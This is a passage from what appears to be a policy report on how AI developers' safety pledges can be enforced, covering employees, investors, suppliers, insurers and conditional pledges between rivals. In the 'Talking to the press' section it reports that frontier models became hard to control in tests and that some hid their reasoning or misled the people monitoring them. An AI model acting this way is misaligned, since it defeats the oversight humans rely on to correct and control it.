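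A broader package, the Great American AI Act, also contained whistleblower protections. Its authors split it into smaller bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Securities law offers another route when a company has misled investors. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. Federal rules forbid such agreements, so the complaint did not depend on whether OpenAI's models were dangerous. Since Anthropic's stock market listing, its employees also have the federal protections for staff of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. These could help an employee who knew that Anthropic had falsely told investors it was keeping a safety commitment.

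### Talking to the press

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources said these models had become difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

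Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some may not have been employees, and the two companies employ thousands of people, so her report does not show how widely staff shared these fears.

Six days later, Anthropic announced its training delay, its pause on general releases and the 14-day wait. The measures overlap with the concerns that Mills reported, but her article cannot have caused the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, according to Tech Trenches, and a company spokesperson mentioned it to Mills. Employees may have argued for a delay before October, but there is no public evidence that they did. Anthropic has not said when it decided on the other two measures, so the article could have influenced them.

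The measures also fall well short of what the most worried insiders wanted. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". A company that pauses releases still uses the models internally, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

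The article had a more visible effect on politicians. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. His party had just won both chambers of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who have promised to investigate technology companies. From January, these chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which could compel executives to answer questions they can decline when a journalist asks.

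### What an employee needs to know

To report a broken promise, an employee has to know what the company promised and be able to see what it did. A single team could see some breaches. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, would know if they had used a new model for capability work during the 14-day wait. Other breaches show up only in information from across the company. Members of OpenAI's superalignment team could tell that managers had refused their requests for chips, but they would have needed company-wide figures to prove that the team was getting less than 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

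Employees may find it even harder to prove that a company broke a promise that depends on a judgment. To show that a company should have paused because its safeguards were inadequate, an employee would need the results of the capability tests and details of the safeguards, and would then have to persuade others that the safeguards fell too far short of what those capabilities required. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the company's scaling policy, so an employee who reads a vague clause more strictly than the officer does may be unable to prove a breach.

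Anthropic makes it easier for employees to object by sharing its unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have regular security clearance. They can compare the full text with the published version and object if the company has removed something important. Staff can also learn about new capabilities during the deployment lag, the time between a company having a capability internally and outsiders being able to see it. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer lag makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. An employee who told a regulator about a secret training run could shorten that lag.

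Tighter security may leave fewer employees able to notice and report a broken promise. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what employees can access, including the chief executive. It also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders. These precautions make it harder to steal or misuse a model, but an employee gathering evidence of a broken promise could be mistaken for a thief. The same logs could prove a breach, provided that someone other than the company's executives is allowed to read them.

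## Investors, suppliers and government customers

Employees can expose a broken promise, but investors, chip suppliers and customers can make a developer lose far more money for breaking it. They can also punish a company for keeping its word, as the US government did to Anthropic in 2026.

### Long contracts for computing power

Developers order computing power years in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. In November the company disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The two totals are hard to compare because many of the payments in the November figure run until 2045.

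The largest contracts are with companies that have other interests in Anthropic. The amounts below come from the Los Angeles Times and from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Other relationship |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Rival developer |
| Google | $114.5 billion | Investor and rival developer |
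| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Investor and rival developer |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Investor and rival developer |

Anthropic cannot cancel several of these deals, but many of its customers can stop buying at any time. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much people use its models, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of defaulting on its financing agreements.

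A short delay in training adds little to this risk. Anthropic's contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or about $8 billion every six weeks, whether or not it trains a new model. Postponing a training run therefore saves no money, but Anthropic can use the chips in the meantime to serve customers or do safety research.

A pause of several years would be much harder to afford. About half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That averages a little over $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The company therefore has to keep growing to pay for computing power it has already ordered. It also told investors that its success depends largely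 on continuing to develop the most capable models.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could probably afford a short one. Mowshowitz reports that the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, nearly twice the following year's computing commitments. But the long contracts it has since signed have made a long pause more expensive than it would have been in 2023.

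### What investors can do

Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to go faster would have little formal power to make it do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, a single share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The business partners that hold shares mostly have no votes.

This protects the founders from investors who object to a broken promise as well as from those who object to a delay. Either group can still sell its shares or refuse to provide more money. A falling share price would also reduce the wealth of Anthropic's employees, who might then press its leaders to change course.

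Investors have commercial reasons to care about safety. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said that misbehaving models raised doubts about whether the business could grow. The article also reports that Altman had signalled OpenAI would not go ahead with its own listing amid mounting safety risks. But shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however much harm the company does to other people.

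Investors with stakes in several rivals have more reason to favour restraint. The companies in Gan's model resist delay mainly because they might lose the prize to a competitor. An investor with equal stakes in all of them wouldn't mind which one won, and would accept a delay for a much smaller gain in safety than the companies would. Index funds are close to this position when the developers are listed, and Microsoft owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the funds nor Microsoft has the votes to make Anthropic slow down.

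Lenders could write a safety promise into a loan. Some companies already issue bonds whose interest rate rises, typically by a quarter of a percentage point, if they miss an environmental target. On a $10 billion bond, that increase would cost a developer $25 million a year, far less than the roughly $13 billion that a $500 billion company in Gan's model could gain by breaking from a slow pace it shared with its rivals.

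### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had an opportunity in its prospectus to tell investors how much profit it would sacrifice for safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors a legal basis for accepting a costly delay, but doesn't specify when they should accept one. Axios suggested that the duty could lead some investors to value the shares less.

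According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed its next training run. Mowshowitz, however, reads the prospectus as ruling out a broader slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company would admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but the other steps in Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier would have to apply across the industry. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI.

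Anthropic gave investors little information about what its safety work costs. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company called the work "resource-intensive" in a draft and said the returns were unclear, but gave no total. Anthropic had separately said that safety used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July. Gan assumes that safety research receives 5% of all computing power, including what companies use to serve customers. Anthropic's share on that measure would be below 6%.

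The company warned that it might have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense" if it discovered a dangerous ability after release, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Such a warning makes it easier to accept a loss later, because shareholders can hardly claim they weren't told, but it is much weaker than a promise to bear the expense.

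David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the need to attract investors influenced what Anthropic was prepared to promise, even though those investors would never control the company. A more specific promise would have carried more legal risk, since securities law lets investors sue over materially false statements and consumer law forbids deceptive claims.

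Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could in principle enforce a promise against shareholders' wishes. It elects most of the directors, and its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the Trust in choosing these directors.

According to the Los Angeles Times, one of the murkier parts of the arrangement is what would happen if the Trust's directors tried to stop a project that the founders wanted to continue. Mowshowitz believes the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. Even a determined board majority would have trouble identifying a breach, because Anthropic no longer firmly promises to pause.

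### The listing and the rise on 30 November

Investors bought the shares eagerly despite the warnings. Anthropic had expected a price of $70 to $78 but sold the shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. The public offering raised about $81.3 billion, and a private sale to business partners raised another $26 billion. If Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay, as Tech Trenches says, then a delay of this length did not prevent a record share sale. Nobody knows whether investors would have paid more without it.

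On 30 November, when Anthropic publicly announced the delay, its shares rose by about 7% in the morning and nearly 16% by the close. Investors may have been rewarding its restraint, but Anthropic was also joining stock indexes run by MSCI at the end of that day, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares of companies that join it. These funds often buy close to the end of trading, which could explain why the shares kept rising after the morning.

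The bank Berenberg estimated that index funds could buy more than $19 billion worth of Anthropic shares in the first month of trading, while the research firm Intropic put the figure at 29% of the shares sold in the offering, according to *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026). These estimates cover several indexes, so only part of the buying would have happened on 30 November. But *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle* (Asianet Newsable) reports that the offering covered only about 6% of the company, and the price can move sharply when so few shares are available.

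Joining an index doesn't guarantee that a company's share price will rise, because traders know about it in advance and can buy early. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Anthropic's shares fell below $83 on 24 November during a wider sell-off in technology stocks, then recovered to $85.90 before trading opened on 27 November, according to Zoller (2026), in *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus*.

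The size of the rise is another reason to doubt that the delay caused all of it. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, so a 16% rise added roughly $250 billion. Six weeks of extra safety work seems unlikely to be worth that much to shareholders, especially if they already knew about it. They may have been reacting to other parts of the announcement or to unrelated news.

The rise suggests that investors did not punish the announcement severely, but the index funds' purchases could have hidden a modest penalty. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare the change in the company's share price just before and after the announcement with the changes at similar companies. Even that would only show how investors respond to a six-week delay, which may not predict how they would respond to a year-long one.

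### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. The company's terms ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

The government did much more than end the contract. Nolan reports that in February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. The contract's maximum value was less than 5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but the designation threatened its sales to other customers, including companies that work for the military. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however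 the courts ruled, and that customers might demand extra protections in their contracts.

Within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said it contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Critics thought its wording still left room for surveillance, and after a public backlash OpenAI added a more explicit ban on deliberately spying on Americans. Altman admitted the company had rushed the announcement.

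Some of the public rewarded Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend, and some ChatGPT users announced that they were leaving. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the limits Anthropic had defended. App charts measure downloads, which are weak evidence of revenue for a company that sells mainly to businesses. But the public reaction probably influenced the wording of OpenAI's contract, so one company's refusal can affect a rival's terms even when the rival gets the business.

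The dispute then moved to the courts. According to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had acted under two supply-chain laws. Challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic fought in two courts at once. In August a district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the appeals court upheld the designation. By 26 October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

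### Why a usage limit may be easier to keep

Anthropic kept its limits on military use in the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause. Its leaders may have cared more about the limits, but a usage limit is also easier to keep than a promise to pause.

A company that sets a usage limit mainly loses the customers who want the forbidden use. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and still train its next model as fast as before. The government did Anthropic further harm by punishing it in other ways, but this did not stop the company from developing new models. A long pause, by contrast, affects the whole business, and the company may fall further behind its rivals each month.

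The Pentagon knew what Anthropic had refused and would have noticed immediately if the company had given in. Keeping that secret would also have required many people in government to stay quiet. By contrast, no outside customer is sure to notice when a company shortens a safety review or quietly speeds up training.

The limits were also easy for the public to understand. Many people dislike the idea of a government using AI to spy on them, but few would know whether a company had paused long enough or had good enough safeguards. Anthropic could therefore expect more public support for refusing the Pentagon than for delaying a training run, and more anger if it gave in.

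Anthropic can keep its own models out of autonomous weapons whatever OpenAI does, although the Pentagon may get the same capability elsewhere. The benefit of a pause depends much more on whether competitors pause too. So Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that a developer can accept a substantial penalty to keep a promise, but weaker evidence that it would slow down while rivals kept going.

In this case the government used its buying power to punish restraint, which raises *C*, the cost of keeping the promise, for a company deciding whether to keep a similar limit in future. A government customer could instead buy only from developers that kept their safety commitments.

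### Chip makers and cloud providers

No developer can train a frontier model without chips, so a supplier that insisted on a safety commitment could be very powerful. The published accounts of Anthropic's computing contracts describe amounts, dates and capacity but mention no requirement that Anthropic keep its safety promises, though the full contracts may contain unreported terms.

The closest precedent may be the joint Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft created to approve releases of powerful models. As OpenAI's main cloud provider and largest investor, Microsoft might have held OpenAI to the board's procedure, but in 2022 Microsoft itself tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it in 2024.

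Suppliers have weak reasons to enforce such a condition. A cloud provider that cut off a developer would lose a customer worth tens of billions of dollars, so both sides could gain by waiving the condition, much as Schelling's house seller could gain by paying to cancel the buyer's bet. Kommersant's *Anthropic заявила о планах привлечь до $90 млрд на IPO* lists seven companies that joined Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. If they enforced a condition against Anthropic, they would also risk reducing the value of their shares in it.

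Suppliers also have little reason to punish a short delay. A developer that cannot cancel its contract must pay for the chips whether it uses them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A long pause would worry a supplier more, because the developer might order fewer chips in future or become unable to pay. Suppliers that build their own models could even benefit from a customer's pause, because a rival would slow down.

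A supplier could still help outsiders check a promise. A cloud provider can see how many chips a developer is using and for how long, which might reveal a large training run during a supposed pause. But Anthropic spreads its computing across several providers, so no single one could see everything. Anthropic would also have good reason not to share details of its research with companies that compete with it.

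### The case for compulsory insurance

Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents because they pay for them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers can reduce harm by charging careless customers more, inspecting their work, and refusing to cover those who don't follow safety rules. An insurer could therefore raise a developer's premium for breaking a safety commitment. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea, though he says it did not fund the research.

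One argument for compulsory insurance is that a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion causes $2 trillion in damage, its victims cannot collect the remaining $1.5 trillion from it. The developer therefore has less reason to prevent the largest accidents. Insurance can make it pay for more of the risk in advance, through premiums.

But insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else will pay part of the cost of an accident. Insurers reduce harm only if their inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. Trout acknowledges that insurers sometimes fail. Some have charged too little to win customers from other insurers, and some have encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information.

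He therefore recommends a narrow rule that would require developers to insure against catastrophes and leave routine accidents to ordinary policies. Ideally, a single specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, so that no competing insurer could offer them easier terms. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Each developer would then share the cost of its rivals' accidents, and so have a reason to want those rivals inspected. He would forbid a developer from relying on an insurer it alone owned, since the risk would stay within the company.

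Trout does not expect such an insurer to emerge without government action. The amount of cover available may be a more serious limit. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance also cannot compensate anyone for an accident that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

Insurance premiums could help enforce a safety commitment, but a rough calculation suggests their effect may be limited. Suppose that keeping the commitment halves the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. If the insurer covers the whole loss and charges only the expected cost, the developer saves $500 million a year. If the policy pays no more than $10 billion, it saves $50 million. Either saving could be enough to pay for better safeguards, but both are small compared with the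 $13 billion that the company in Gan's model could gain by abandoning a slow pace shared with its rivals.

An insurer that refused cover would have much more power over a developer than one that raised the price. If the law forbade developers to operate without insurance, a developer that was refused cover would have to stop operating. The insurer, a private company, would then have some of the power of a licensing authority, but the law would work only if the government were willing to shut down a developer that carried on uninsured.

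Insurers would also have to judge risks with almost no past losses to study. Trout considers this objection, along with the dangers that insurers would lobby for rules that suited them and that governments would rely on insurance instead of regulating developers directly. He examines how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks, but a developer's next model may be dangerous in ways that insurers have not had to assess in any of those markets. If an insurer used the developer's own tests to set the premium, the developer would have another reason not to look too hard for danger.

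## How conditional pledges between rivals are written

A developer that fears losing ground by slowing down alone can promise to slow down if its rivals do too. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 acknowledged that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. A conditional pledge removes this fear in principle, because the company doesn't have to slow down until its rivals join, but whether it ever has to depends on how the pledge is written.

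### Five parts of a conditional pledge

- The *trigger* is the event that brings the pledge into force, such as a rival's pause.
- The *promised action* is what the company will then do.
- The *companies covered* are the rivals whose conduct counts.
- The *evidence* is whatever shows that the trigger has occurred, and somebody has to judge it.
- The *exit* is the condition that releases the company from its promise.

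A flaw in any one of these parts can make a pledge fail. For example, a company risks very little by promising to stop all training once its rivals stop, if it alone decides whether they have.

### OpenAI's two clauses

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI pledged that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

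OpenAI has promised a drastic step, to stop competing and help a rival, but it decides for itself whether the rival is close enough and has the right values. Two developers a few months apart may also each believe they are ahead, in which case neither would stop even if both had made this promise. In 2026 OpenAI was still competing with every other frontier developer.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to loosen its requirements in response to a rival. When announcing the framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own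 safeguards stronger than the rival's, which sets a minimum that depends on how strong the rival's safeguards are.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, describes three situations in which competitors' conduct changes what Anthropic must do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

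If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and will again delay until it can do so.

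In the remaining scenario, a competitor has a single better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost. Anthropic will then "make a significant effort" to match its performance but "will not necessarily delay" anything to do so.

| Clause | Trigger | Promised action | Rivals covered | Evidence | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful rival nears AGI | Stop competing and help | Any one | OpenAI's judgment | None stated |
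| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May loosen its own safeguards | Any one | OpenAI's own confirmation | None stated |
| Anthropic, in the lead | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until risk is contained | All | "Clear evidence" | Lead no longer significant |
| Anthropic, careful rivals | All rivals with such models contain the risk | Match them, delaying if necessary | All with such models | "Strong evidence" | A rival stops containing the risk |
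| Anthropic, better safeguard | A rival has one that Anthropic could copy | Try to match it, perhaps without delay | Any one | "Strong evidence" | None stated |

Neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

A single careless company can therefore release Anthropic from its promise to match the others and give OpenAI grounds to loosen its safeguards. If a developer has three rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of being careful, there is only a 51% chance that all three will be careful.

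The pledge is also weak because Anthropic, as it concedes in the appendix, will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Outside experts would struggle too, because companies define dangerous capabilities so differently that third parties have difficulty verifying whether a model has crossed a threshold (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

A company may find it hard to classify even its own models. Tech Trenches reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR measured well-specified tasks and compared Anthropic's pace with a more recent period than 2018 to 2024, so its estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic fitted two years of progress into one, though it sounds close. Anthropic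 has also revised its threshold for automated research since version 3.0.

In June 2026 Anthropic made a simpler pledge, to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, describes the pledge as applying only if every rival joined. On that reading, any one rival could keep the pledge from taking effect by refusing to slow down.

### The September essay and what followed

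*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposes three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" only to admitting the evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents, and examine its finished models and how it trained them.

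He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Of the five parts, Anthropic offered to supply the evidence before anyone had agreed on a trigger or an action. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as adding that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while they wait for laws.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. They may not have been endorsing the same action. Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To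 Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that only withheld capabilities could still compete to develop stronger models internally.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the campaign was a bid to capture regulators or an election stunt.

Altman, who matched the commitment on evaluators, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). His promise was also unconditional, so neither company's failure to deliver would have released the other from its commitment.

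Both have partly delivered. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

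Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needed Anthropic's approval to publish when it was reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report. OpenAI followed in November with its agreements with four organisations.

Neither company has agreed to a shared limit on speed. On 30 November OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches objects that OpenAI set no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. OpenAI's proposed mutual pledge left most of the five parts unspecified.

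### Perplexity as a shared trigger

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested something more specific. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the *N* tokens that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

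log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower scores are better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own log-perplexity scores, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. If the scores use natural logarithms, a model in that range typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%, up from 37% for GPT-3.5.

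He wants developers to commit not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The commitment would end at a concrete milestone, such as the development of a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would first agree on one limit and eventually on a framework for later ones.

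Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several problems with the measure that Pachocki admits. Developers train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses progress made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and as models approach it, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability.

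OpenAI measured its scores on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Rivals could not use the same test unless OpenAI shared the code, and a company that had the code could train on it and spoil the test. Differences in how models divide text into tokens also affect the scores. Measuring per character could correct for this, but not for differences in training data.

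For a pledge, the most important flaw in this measure is that it misses gains from later training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in those years. A company could keep such a pledge while improving its models rapidly through reinforcement learning.

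A limit on perplexity still has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it would catch pretraining gains that come from using computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who notes that much of the recent acceleration comes from such efficiency gains.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Publishing them is the only part of his plan that OpenAI has visibly carried out. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026), citing Reuters, notes that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The article reports no response from other developers.

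### Why matching promises can leave both companies racing

Suppose that rivals solve the measurement problems and two of them each promise to pause if the other does. Both keep their word if they both pause, but they also keep it if neither ever pauses, because neither condition is met. The promises rule out only the case in which one company pauses and the other carries on.

Which outcome the companies reach depends on what each expects of the other. The table gives a company's payoff in a simple example.

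| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 2 | 1 |

Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and neither would gain by breaking a joint pause. But a company that pauses alone gets nothing. If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing pays only if

3*p* > 1 + *p*,

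which means that *p* must be above 1/2. Economists call this an assurance game, because each side needs only to feel sure enough of the other.

More rivals make that harder. Suppose that a company has three rivals, and that pausing earns it the 3 points if all of them pause but nothing if any of them races. If each rival independently pauses with probability *p*, then *p*³ must exceed 1/2, so each must be about 79% likely to pause. With ten rivals, the figure rises to 93%. But independence is a pessimistic assumption. If the rivals would all respond to a frightening accident in the same way, the requirement falls back towards 50%.

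The game also assumes that a company would rather join a pause than exploit one. Axios called the slowdown a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which a company does best by racing while others pause. If racing alone scored 4 points here instead of 2, each company would race regardless of what it expected others to do, as in Gan's model of a one-time choice of speed. Assurance that others would pause would then not be enough, and a pledge would work only if companies could detect and punish a breach.

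### How to get rivals to start together

Companies that will each pause only if their rivals do can avoid deadlock by making their pledges depend on rivals' signatures instead. All of them can then sign while still racing and stop on an agreed date. Treaties often work this way. The Paris climate agreement took effect 30 days after at least 55 parties, responsible for at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined.

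A threshold like that also sets a *minimum participation*, which protects early signatories. In the example with three rivals, the pledge could take effect only when all four companies have signed. A company that signs would then get 3 points if the others sign and keep their word. If any of them refuses, the company that signed keeps racing and gets 1 point, the same as if it had never signed. Signing is therefore worthwhile even if the chance that the others join is far below 50%, as long as signatories comply.

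*Staged steps* help when companies doubt each other's compliance. Suppose that two companies divide a pause into six equal stages, look at what the other did after each stage, and race for good once the other has raced. A company that trusts the wrong rival now loses only one stage, so it ends up with 5/6 of a point instead of zero. A company that races from the beginning against a willing rival gains its advantage for only one stage and ends up with 7/6. Pausing then pays if

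3*p* + (5/6)(1 − *p*) > (7/6)*p* + (1 − *p*),

or whenever *p* is above 1/12. With three rivals, each needs to be only about 44% likely to cooperate, instead of 79%.

The calculation treats every stage as equally valuable and assumes that companies can see what their rivals did. In practice, a two-month pause may achieve much less than a sixth of what a year-long pause would, but it could show whether a longer pause is possible.

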